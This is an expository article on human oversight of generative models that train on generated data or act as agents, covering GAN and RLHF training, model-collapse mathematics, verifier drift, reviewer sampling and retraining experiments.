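# Human oversight of generative models that train on their own output or act on their own

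## Where people can check a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that learns the distribution of its training data (which patterns occur and how often) and uses it to produce new text, images, program code or tables of figures. Human oversight of such a model means that people with the necessary knowledge and authority monitor, check, correct, override or stop it. They can do this at points ranging from the first choice of training data to the last message or payment that a finished system sends.

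Two developments remove some of the occasions for people to check a model. Developers increasingly train models on data that other models made, so no person has seen some of what a model learns from. They also increasingly build models into agents, which plan and carry out steps with tools such as a browser, a code environment or a payment system, and can work for long stretches without asking anyone. How much oversight is lost depends on what people contributed at each point before, which varies greatly between kinds of model. People have had a large part in the training signal of language models, but have almost none in that of a generative adversarial network (GAN).

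### The generator and the discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator, G, turns a string of random numbers, z, into an example such as an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image, x, and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data rather than from G. Both networks train on one quantity, V:

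$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

𝔼 means an average. The first term averages log D(x) over real images, which is high when D scores them near 1. The second averages log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs, which is high when D scores generated images near 0. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise V and adjusting G to lower it. G can lower V only by producing images that D rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared G to counterfeiters and D to police.

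"Generative Adversarial Nets" also proves where the game would end if both networks had unlimited capacity and the discriminator D reached its best response at every step. For a fixed generator, the best D returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated images at x. The generator does best when p_g equals p_data. D then returns ½ for every image, so it cannot distinguish real images from generated ones, and the game's value V is −log 4.

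No term in V represents a person. People choose the real images, which determine p_data, set the size of the networks and the pace of training, look at samples, and decide whether to release the result. Looking at samples is a limited check because a GAN has no explicit representation of p_g. Nobody can look up how probable a rare kind of image is under the model; they can only generate images and see whether it appears. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) warned of a "Helvetica scenario", now usually called mode collapse, in which G maps many different random inputs to the same output.

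Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, measured how much can go missing. Their test set had 1,000 kinds of image, all equally common. A stabilised version of the classic loss produced 693 of them. A different loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one, recovered all 1,000. They could count because a separate classifier labelled the output. A person leafing through the same images would have seen plausible digits, and would have had little chance of noticing that 307 kinds never appeared. (Mode collapse happens within one training run. Model collapse, the loss of rare cases and then of variety and accuracy when models repeatedly train on model output, is a separate matter.)

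GANs have since lost most of their place in image generation. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) describes diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, as the primary tools, though they often take a lot of computation to run. A GAN makes an image in a single pass, so developers commonly distil a diffusion model into a GAN by training a fast generator to reproduce what the slow one makes. The survey *Style Transfer* (2025) lists related methods that use a discriminator to help compress a diffusion model into one step or fine-tune it. When the reference images come from the diffusion model, model output replaces even the data that people chose in the original scheme.

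### One token at a time

An autoregressive language model writes text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model's probability for a text of T tokens is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the last, each given all the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the model to give high probability to texts in the training corpus. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

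Nobody grades a model's answers during pretraining, because the right answer is always the next token of an existing text. People instead choose the sources and filters for that text. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, put the size of pretraining corpora at billions of documents, so people can do little more than set selection rules and read samples.

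A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) gives an example. When Lambert gave a strong pretrained model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it added George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and a note on the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

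Much of that further training began with people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are sample answers for the model to imitate, for about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked between four and nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned to score each answer so that the difference between two scores is the log odds that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer, so a difference of 0 means even odds and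 a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The reinforcement learning stage then used some 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels, and the reward model graded the answers.

The review rate, the share of outputs that a person examines, had already dropped to zero in 2022 for one stage of training, where a reward model took the place of human reviewers. Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose rankings weren't used in training, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The reward models thus came close to the rate at which people agree with one another, and disagreement among people limits how much better any such model could do. As a result of the training, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks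 where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, the share of answers containing invented material fell from 41% to 21%.

Developers now automate more of the grading. Lambert lists three kinds of training after pretraining: training on demonstrations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning in domains where answers are verifiable, as in much of mathematics and code. For skills that are harder to verify, developers also have a language model draft grading criteria for each prompt and grade the answers against them. A person then writes the instructions for the model that drafts the criteria, instead of grading the answers. Grades that come from a model instead of a person are called AI feedback, and they are cheap enough to cover every answer.

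| Stage | What people do in a GAN | What people do in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Pick and clean the real examples | Pick sources, set filters, read samples |
| Main training signal | Nothing: the discriminator supplies it | Nothing: the next token of an existing text supplies it |
| Shaping behaviour | Change settings and retrain | Write demonstrations, rank answers, write instructions for automatic graders |
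| Before release | Inspect samples, compare statistics with real data | Rate answers, run tests, look for harmful output |
| In use | Keep or discard what comes out | Read answers; approve, correct or stop actions |

### Why a paragraph is harder to check than a score

When a bank uses a model to score loan applications, the model returns one number per applicant. Once the bank knows who defaulted, it can calculate how well the scores predicted defaults, across all applicants or within any group it chooses. It can't do the same calculation if a language model writes an assessment of each applicant instead, because there is no number to compare with the outcome.

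Relins and Birks, who write about police use of AI, argue that a written analysis is harder to check than an image classifier's output. Whoever defines a classification task also defines the right answers, but a written analysis has no predefined right answer. The same fact can be worded in countless ways, and an analysis in which every sentence is true can still reason badly, leave out a relevant fact or mislead the reader. Their paper is a preprint that calls for a pause in operational police use of generative models, and it reports no measurements of its own. Its argument applies least to mathematics and code, where a program can test the result, though they cite tests by another researcher, Rein, in which code that passed its checks was often unfit for use.

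Fluency also makes a model's answers harder to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects studies in which users took a polished style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate, although wrong answers can have both.

A labeler can say which of two answers is better without knowing the ideal one, so RLHF can use judgements that nobody could write down as a rule. But the rankings record preferences, which may not match what is correct. If two labelers both prefer a confident wrong answer, their agreement trains the reward model to favor it.

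### How generated data gets into training

Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data produced by another AI system, whether new text or a rewrite of existing text. It can reach a model by different routes, and who decided to use it varies by route.

Some synthetic data enters training sets by accident. People publish text and images that models made, and a program that collects web pages for the next training set collects those too. Often no one has recorded which pages these are, so people cannot filter them out by origin. Researchers now study how to detect such contamination, and *SynthSentry* (2026) deals with detecting it in the training data of language models.

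Developers also deliberately train models on data from a stronger model, which is commonly called distillation. The smaller model trains on the larger one's answers or, in a more technical version, on the probabilities the larger one gives to each possible next token. A model now writes the kind of demonstration answers that contractors wrote for InstructGPT, and people choose the model, the prompts and the filter. People give up less of their role when the stronger model only reworks human writing. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such rewriting, for instance of web pages into questions and answers, from methods in which several copies of a model produce data by debating or playing against each other with no outside feedback.

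The training data can also come from the model being trained, or from an earlier version of it. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes one such procedure. The model receives questions without answers, produces several solutions to each, checks them in response to further prompts, and then trains on those that passed. Tests of the separate parts showed that leaving out the filter could make the model worse and that stricter checking could improve the data. The paper warns that this kind of training can reinforce systematic mistakes or make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. There is no independent grader, so a misunderstanding that leads the model to make an error may also keep it from catching that error.

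Self-generated data is only part of the problem, since ordinary RLHF also trains on the model's own answers. In InstructGPT, the answers that people ranked came mostly from earlier versions of the model, and during reinforcement learning the model produced every answer it trained on. The verifier, meaning whatever decides which generated examples count and for how much, tied this training to human judgement. A verifier can be a person, a program that runs a test, a model trained on human rankings, or the model itself, so two developers who use equal amounts of synthetic data can have very different amounts of oversight.

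### From answers to actions

A language model becomes an agent when software runs it in a short loop, which Lambert sets out in a few lines of code. The model outputs a tool request, such as a search or a program to run. The software executes the request, appends the result to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer with no tool request. This code doesn't pause for human approval, so a developer who wants it has to add a step between the request and its execution.

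Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action, which helps show where a person is involved. In a chat, the model supplies only the output, and the user decides whether to believe it and what to do. But the chat lacks an earlier check. An adviser who writes a letter takes responsibility for it, whereas a chatbot's user is often the first person to read what it wrote.

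A supervised agent chooses its own steps and asks before taking some of them. The user can veto those steps but no longer reads everything they depend on. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents produce too many plans, tool calls and intermediate results, too quickly, for people to review them meaningfully. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who see request after request stop paying attention to what they approve. Another of their concerns, so far more an argument than a finding, is that if developers reuse people's interactions with agents for training, a careless click on "approve" could teach the next model that the action was good.

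An unsupervised agent acts without asking, so people cannot veto an action beforehand. They can still set permissions and spending limits in advance, use a kill switch to halt the system or return it to human operation at once, and read the logs afterwards. These controls may be enough if the agent sorts files and someone has a backup, but they are of little use if it makes a payment nobody can reverse. The agent's actions also leave records, and Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that actions thus become new data. A later model may train on these records, which would combine acting without supervision with training on model output.

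### What an overseer needs

A common set of terms classifies human oversight by the person's role. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system run and steps in when needed. A person in command sets the limits and judges the overall results without following individual decisions. For an agent that pays invoices, these would be a clerk who releases every payment, a clerk who watches the queue and can freeze it, and a finance director who caps the amounts and reviews the results each month. The terms are used loosely, and Mitchell and colleagues also count labelling data and giving feedback as "human in the loop".

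None of these labels shows whether the oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and sets out four conditions the person must meet for it to be effective, each necessary and all four together sufficient.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only the appearance of it.
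- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on that action and carry it out. Someone whose job is to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles where nothing ever happens may be unable to keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight amounts to responsibility plus the right intentions. They then compare the scheme with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the law's rule on human oversight.

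This is conceptual work by specialists in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, who present it as one workable account among several. Their definitions depend heavily on the words "sufficient" and "suitable", and only an experiment can show how much knowledge is enough to catch a wrong figure in a forty-page report. One relevant experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), studied people overseeing a drone. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had such a choice. This fits the idea that power and knowledge are linked, but the experiment measured how people felt about the crash, not whether they could have prevented it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) used workshops and theories of work design to derive requirements that correspond to the four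 conditions, and adds that overseers need to find their contribution meaningful.

The conditions are most useful for telling apart losses of oversight that otherwise look alike. When generated text from the web gets into training data, the people who select the data lack epistemic access, because they could exclude the text but cannot detect it. When an agent acts unsupervised, its owner lacks causal power at the moment of action, however much the owner knows. Approval fatigue weakens self-control while power and information stay nominally intact. A user who oversees an agent doing the user's own work has mixed intentions, wanting both to avert the risk and to get the job finished. An approval button helps with the unsupervised agent, but it does nothing about the contaminated data and may make the fatigue worse.

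### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether such losses do measurable harm, and each has different uses. Mathematics can show what must happen when a model trains on generated data under stated assumptions, such as how much human data stays in the mix, but it cannot show that a commercial system meets those assumptions. Under the 2014 theorem, for example, a GAN should copy its data perfectly, but an actual network trained with the classic loss function missed 307 of 1,000 kinds of image. Experiments can test actual models and vary one cause at a time, but they usually use smaller models than those in commercial use and fewer rounds of retraining than people worry about.

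Experiments can measure how often human reviewers miss errors, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. But participants may behave differently when handling a real customer's money or late in a long shift. Usage records show how often people approve, interrupt or leave an agent alone during real work, but rarely whether they were right to do so. Surveys and interviews add people's reasons, though only as they remember and choose to report them. A case report shows that a failure can happen and may trace how it happened, but it can't give a failure rate because uneventful runs aren't written up. Financial rules and controls show what firms must do and how they cap, reverse and pay for errors that oversight missed, but not how well firms comply or how much harm the controls prevent.

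## What the mathematics says about retraining on generated data

The easiest generative model to follow through many rounds of retraining is a bell curve, or Gaussian, which has two parameters, a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose a developer fits a Gaussian to real measurements, draws n new values from it, throws the real measurements away and fits a second Gaussian to the new values. The developer then draws n values from the second to fit a third, and so on. No one looks at the values and no new measurements come in, so the procedure alone causes any change in the curve.

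### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, picks the parameters that make the observed values most probable. (Pretraining a language model follows the same principle.) For a Gaussian, the fitted mean is the average of the sample and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from that average. The values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out slightly low. If σ²ₖ is the variance after k generations, its expected value is

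$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k\sigma_0^2$$

With n = 100 the expected loss is 1% per generation. After 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰ remains, or about 37% of the original variance.

The standard correction for this bias, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that with the correction the expected variance stays at its original value, yet the variance in practically every individual chain of models still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a factor of 1.2 followed by one of 0.8 leaves only 0.96 of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most chains, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average up. In the uncorrected procedure, a typical chain has only about 13% of its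 variance left after 100 generations. The 37% above is higher because it is an average, which a few such chains raise.

The mean moves too, because sampling error carries over from each generation to the next. In the uncorrected procedure, the expected squared distance between the first mean and the last equals the original variance. The final model therefore produces only a single value, typically about one standard deviation from the original mean.

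How soon the standard deviation shrinks depends on the number of samples per generation. The bound that Suresh and colleagues derive implies that with 100 samples, about 2,100 generations are enough to be 95% sure that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value. With a million samples, it takes about 21 million generations, each of which represents training a new model from scratch. They call the distributions they study "almost toy-like" and conclude that forgetting through sampling error alone takes a long time when samples are large. This is reassuring about sampling error, but a neural network also makes errors that come from its design or training method, and a larger sample doesn't remove those.

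### How rare cases disappear

Rare cases go much sooner than the overall spread. An event with probability 0.001 is absent from a sample of 1,000 with probability

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If an event is missing from the sample, a model that estimates probabilities by counting gives it a probability of zero. The model never generates the event, so no later model can learn it. If the sample does include the event, it can still be lost in the next generation, where its probability depends on how many copies the sample contained.

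Suresh and colleagues calculate how long a word survives when each model learns only word frequencies from the previous model's output. Survival depends on how often the word occurred in the original corpus. By their formula, a word that occurred 100 times has at least an 86% chance of surviving 100 generations, while a word that occurred once in a large corpus has about a 2% chance. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, restate an earlier result that only one word is left if the process runs long enough, and that each word's chance of being that one equals its share of the original corpus. A word that made up 0.1% of the corpus would therefore be the only one left in one chain of models out of 1,000, on average.

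A neural language model, by contrast, gives every possible token some probability above zero and can give reasonable probabilities to sentences it has never seen, so a case missing from one training set isn't necessarily lost for good. But developers often generate text at a low "temperature", a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely. With two possible outcomes, at probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, halving the temperature squares the odds and makes the rare outcome roughly one in a million. This loss happens in a single round and doesn't depend on chance, so generating more text doesn't slow it, though it does slow the loss from sampling.

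Counting the generated examples in each category may not reveal that a rare category is losing its most typical members. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) separates a rare category from its core, meaning its most typical members, and treats the change in each as inflow minus outflow. When random disturbances alter generated examples before the next round of training, some members of a common category cross into the rare one, while typical members of the rare category scatter away from the core. In a test on small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share.

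### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the examples so far, the developer throws away all earlier data at every step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the developer keeps it. They used linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs. The real outputs are such a sum plus random noise with variance σ². In each generation the developer takes the same T sets of inputs, computes outputs from the latest model, adds fresh noise, and fits a new model.

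If the new outputs replace the old ones, then by an earlier result of Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe the test error after n generations (the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n$$

If the developer keeps the real outputs and every generated set, and fits each model to all of them together, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that it is

$$E_n^{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

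The leading fraction is the error of the first model, which learned from real data only. When each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds that same amount of error again. When the datasets accumulate, the i-th set is only 1/i of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the fitted weights 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. These terms never sum to more than π²/6, so the total error stays within about 1.64 times the first model's error.

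Part of the benefit could come simply from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues include an intermediate case, suggested by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, in which the developer discards all earlier data but generates a new set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of generations, slowly but without limit. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

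| Generation | Replace with a set of the same size | Replace with a growing set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulation is probably closer to what developers do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to Meta's Llama language models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion over three versions. Still, a bounded error is a modest achievement. In the regression example, the hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first, but its error is 63% higher. If all of that data were real, its error would be at most a hundredth of the first model's.

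The proof also assumes that the true relationship is linear, that there are more examples than weights, that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread, and that nobody selects among the outputs. None of these conditions strictly holds for a language model. The part of the argument most likely to carry over is that existing data dilutes each new error, but this needs to be tested on actual networks.

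### How much real data is enough

Researchers disagree about whether mixing in real data prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions from another paper. One requires a catastrophic rise in error, while another counts any rise compared with training on real data alone. Others concern whether rare cases disappear or whether examples appear that the real data would never contain. The hundredth model in the regression example has collapsed under the "any rise" definition but not under the "catastrophic" one.

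This partly explains the conflict between Gerstgrasser and colleagues and *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which reports that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the generated share shrinks to zero. That paper compares its models with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, a demanding standard. Its generated data also come from a different distribution than the real data, which adds a term to the error. When the mismatch is large, it generally increases the error more in larger models. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) respond to a related claim by arguing that a fixed share of real data is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because under accumulation the error can stay bounded even as the real share falls toward zero.

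Neither side has a developer who keeps collecting new pages from the web, some written by people and some by models, with no way to tell which is which. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse that case for a Gaussian in any number of dimensions. The developer starts with some real samples. In round t a new batch arrives, in which each sample comes from the current model with probability αₜ and from the real distribution otherwise. The developer adds the batch to the pool and refits the mean and the covariance (the variances and correlations) to the whole pool. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if, and only if,

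$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_b(t)}{N_{t+1}}=\infty$$

Here n_b(t) is the size of the batch and N_{t+1} is the size of the pool after the batch is added. Each term is the real share of the batch times the batch's share of the pool, so it measures how much fresh real information the round adds. The sum of these terms must grow without limit.

With batches of equal size, a batch's share of the pool falls roughly as 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum behaves like 0.01 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without limit, so the model converges. The model still converges if the real share shrinks slowly enough, for example as 1/ln(t+2), but not if it shrinks as 1/√t. If no real data arrive after the first round, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value, which agrees with the bounded error in the regression case.

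However, convergence can be extremely slow. In the 1% example, the sum is only about 0.14 after a million rounds. As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data. Above one half, it falls as N to the power −2(1 − α), where N is the size of the pool and α is the generated share of each batch. To halve the squared error, a developer needs 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is. At these shares the error first rises, by 25% at 90% generated and by 62% at 99%, before it falls.

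Turgeman and Tirer compare the pooled estimate with one from a developer who can identify and discard every generated sample. In a pool of a million samples with 90 to 95% generated, perfect identification makes the data worth about a thousand times as many real samples as it would be otherwise. When generated samples are a minority, the gain stays bounded however large the pool becomes. Labelling the origin of data therefore matters most when most of the data is generated but a useful amount of real data is still coming in.

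The theorem assumes that the real distribution never changes and that a Gaussian describes it exactly. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) covers a wider class of models fitted by maximum likelihood to accumulating data, and shows that under standard assumptions they too can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per round needs to grow only slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs cases that break those assumptions, in which maximum likelihood would find the right answer from real data but retraining on generated data leads to collapse arbitrarily fast. These cases are artificial, but they show that keeping old data is not always enough to prevent collapse. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image model, and its quality stopped improving when the share of generated data was high, although the theorem predicts that the Gaussian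 model would improve indefinitely.

### What a verifier selects for

So far, every generated example has gone into training, but in practice a verifier often decides which ones do. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of Midjourney, an image service where a user types a prompt, gets four pictures and enlarges the best one. The enlarged pictures end up in a public dataset, which someone may use to train the next model.

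Their mathematical version draws K outputs from the current model and keeps one. Each output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much the selector likes it, and the chance of keeping it is proportional to e^{r(x)}. The next model learns the distribution of the kept outputs exactly. When K is very large, one round changes the probability of an output from pₜ(x) to

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

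Outputs that score above average become more common and the rest become rarer. Ferbach and colleagues prove that for any K of at least 2, the average of e^r rises to the highest value the first model could reach, while the variance of e^r falls to zero. The gain in each round is at least proportional to the remaining variance, so progress slows as the scores become more equal. The process converges to the first model restricted to its top-scoring outputs, so selection cannot add a correct answer that the first model could not produce.

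When K is large, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model. The loop therefore optimises the selector's preferences even though nobody has built a reward model, and the penalty weakens with every round.

Suppose a verifier catches most errors but cannot detect one kind. At the start, 80% of a model's outputs are right, 18% contain ordinary errors, and 2% contain errors the verifier cannot detect. It passes 95% of the right outputs, 20% of those with ordinary errors, and all of those with errors it cannot detect. Out of 100 outputs, 81.6 pass, made up of 76 right ones, 3.6 with ordinary errors, and 2 with errors it cannot detect, so 93% of the outputs that pass are right. If the next model reproduces exactly what passed, and the same verifier checks its output,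 the shares change as follows.

| Rounds completed | Right | Ordinary errors | Unnoticed errors | Share of this model's outputs that the verifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 81.6% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 97.0% | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 96.0% | almost 0 | 4.0% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 75.5% | almost 0 | 24.5% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 19.1% | almost 0 | 80.9% | 99.0% |

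The first few rounds work very well. After that, the ratio of unnoticed errors to right answers grows by about 5% each round, because the verifier wrongly rejects one right answer in 20 but accepts all of these errors. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the pass rate sees steady improvement while accuracy falls from 97% to 19%.

The outcome depends heavily on the pass rates. If the verifier passed the unnoticed errors at 95%, the same rate as right answers, their share would level off at about 2.4%. At 90% it would shrink. The dangerous errors are those the verifier passes more often than right answers, such as a wrong explanation that sounds confident when the correct one sounds hesitant. The example also assumes that the model copies what passed and makes no new errors. A real network generalises, so learning from many right answers might correct some of the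 wrong ones, or a few wrong ones might cause errors on related questions. Few developers would run 50 rounds without changing the verifier.

Mixing in real data limits the drift. Suppose the developer in the example replaces a share m of each training set with examples known to be free of the unnoticed errors. Once the ordinary errors are gone, the unnoticed ones settle at a share of 1 − 20m of the model's output if m is below 5%, and die out if m is above 5%. With 4% clean data, they settle at 20%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. If each round mixes picked outputs with data from a fixed reference distribution, the model stays within a set distance of that distribution. When each image is picked from four, the bound applies only if the picked images make up less than a quarter of the training data.

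An experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, illustrated the theory. The reward was a classifier's confidence, with no preference for any class. The shares of the classes still grew more unequal over the rounds, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in two real photographs for every picked image kept the shares roughly even. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to defend a model against someone who chose examples to mislead it.

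A verifier can also repair outputs instead of rejecting them. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analyse a corrector that moves the model's distribution p toward p*, the best distribution a model of that type can represent:

$$\pi_\gamma p=\frac{p+\gamma p^*}{1+\gamma}$$

The strength γ is 0 for no correction and 1 for an even mixture of the two. In the bound, each round multiplies the effect of a bad starting point by a factor, and correction divides that factor by 1 + γ. If there are 40 generated examples for every 100 real ones and p* is practically the real distribution, about 1.7% of the initial deviation remains after ten rounds without correction, compared with 0.002% when γ = 1. Some error from finite data and imperfect training persists in both cases.

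The theorem applies only when the model is already close to the best one and the share of generated data is limited. Its corrector also depends on p*, which training is supposed to find. Gillman and colleagues approximated the corrector for human movement with a physics simulator, which corrects impossible motions using information that the model lacks. Neither proof gives reason to expect the same benefit from a model that checks its own answers.

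### How many examples a reviewer must read

A person is the obvious candidate to look for errors that an automatic verifier misses, but can usually read only a sample. Suppose that one training example in 10,000 has a serious defect, and that a reviewer recognises 70% of the defects they see. Each randomly chosen example then has a chance of 0.0001 × 0.7 = 0.00007 of producing a find. After N examples, the chance of at least one find is

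$$1-(1-0.00007)^N$$

A reviewer who reads N = 1,000 examples has about a 7% chance of catching at least one defective example. To reach 95%, the reviewer must read about 43,000, which would take about 18 weeks of full-time work at one minute each. Even a reviewer who never missed a defect would need to read about 30,000, so most of the work is needed because the defect is rare. The 70% detection rate is an assumption, and only experiments on people can give a realistic figure for a given task.

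A reviewer who reads 1,000 examples and finds no defects can therefore be 95% confident only that the defect rate is below about 1 in 230. Finding one defect is also much easier than removing them all. At the assumed rate, a dataset of a million examples would contain 100 defects, and a reviewer who read 43,000 examples would find about three. These are useful mainly if they lead to the cause, such as a faulty source or a bad instruction to the generating model, so that the developer can search for the other 97.

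When the goal is to find a first defect, a second reader helps more by reading different examples than by rereading the same ones. If two people read each example and miss defects independently, together they catch 91%, and about 33,000 examples are enough for 95% assurance. But that takes 66,000 readings, compared with 43,000 when one person reads each example. Filtering the data first saves far more work. If an automatic filter can mark a tenth of the data as suspicious, and that tenth holds 80% of the defects, the reviewer needs to read only about 5,300 examples from it.

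These figures assume that the reviewer samples at random from the whole dataset. A reviewer who reads only the first 1,000 examples in one file may have no chance of finding the defects if they came from a different source. The figures also assume that people have the same 70% chance of recognising every defect. If people instead recognise seven kinds of defect in ten and always miss the other three, reading more examples won't reveal those three. A filter that misses the same kinds makes matters worse, because it sends the reviewer to the wrong part of the data.

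The same arithmetic applies to checking whether a model has lost rare cases. A person must look through about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a kind that should occur once in 1,000, and must know beforehand which kind to look for.

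## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

Neural networks differ from bell curves and word counts in ways that could speed up or slow down collapse, so researchers have also retrained networks on their own output. The experiments differ mainly in how much real data remains in the training set and whether a person or program selects which outputs to train on.

### The early experiments on text and images

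Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, each time on text from the previous version. They generated the text with beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Over the generations, the text shifted towards passages to which a model trained on human writing assigns very high probability.

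How the model picks tokens matters a lot. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran a similar loop with different ways of picking tokens. They used two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million), and Wikipedia articles cut into 512-token passages. The model read the first half of each passage and wrote a new second half. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model only on these generated halves. The table shows perplexity on human text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

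| How the model picked tokens | GPT-2, first and tenth model | SmolLM2, first and tenth model |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29.3 → 78.1 | 13.4 → 88.9 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 29.3 → 58.6 | 13.4 → 14.8 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 13.4 → 23.7 |
| Sampling from the 50 likeliest tokens | 29.3 → 48.4 | 13.4 → 19.0 |

SmolLM2's perplexity rose by about 10% under plain sampling and more than sixfold under beam search, with the same data and number of generations. Developers rarely use beam search for open-ended writing, so that result overstates the damage they should expect.

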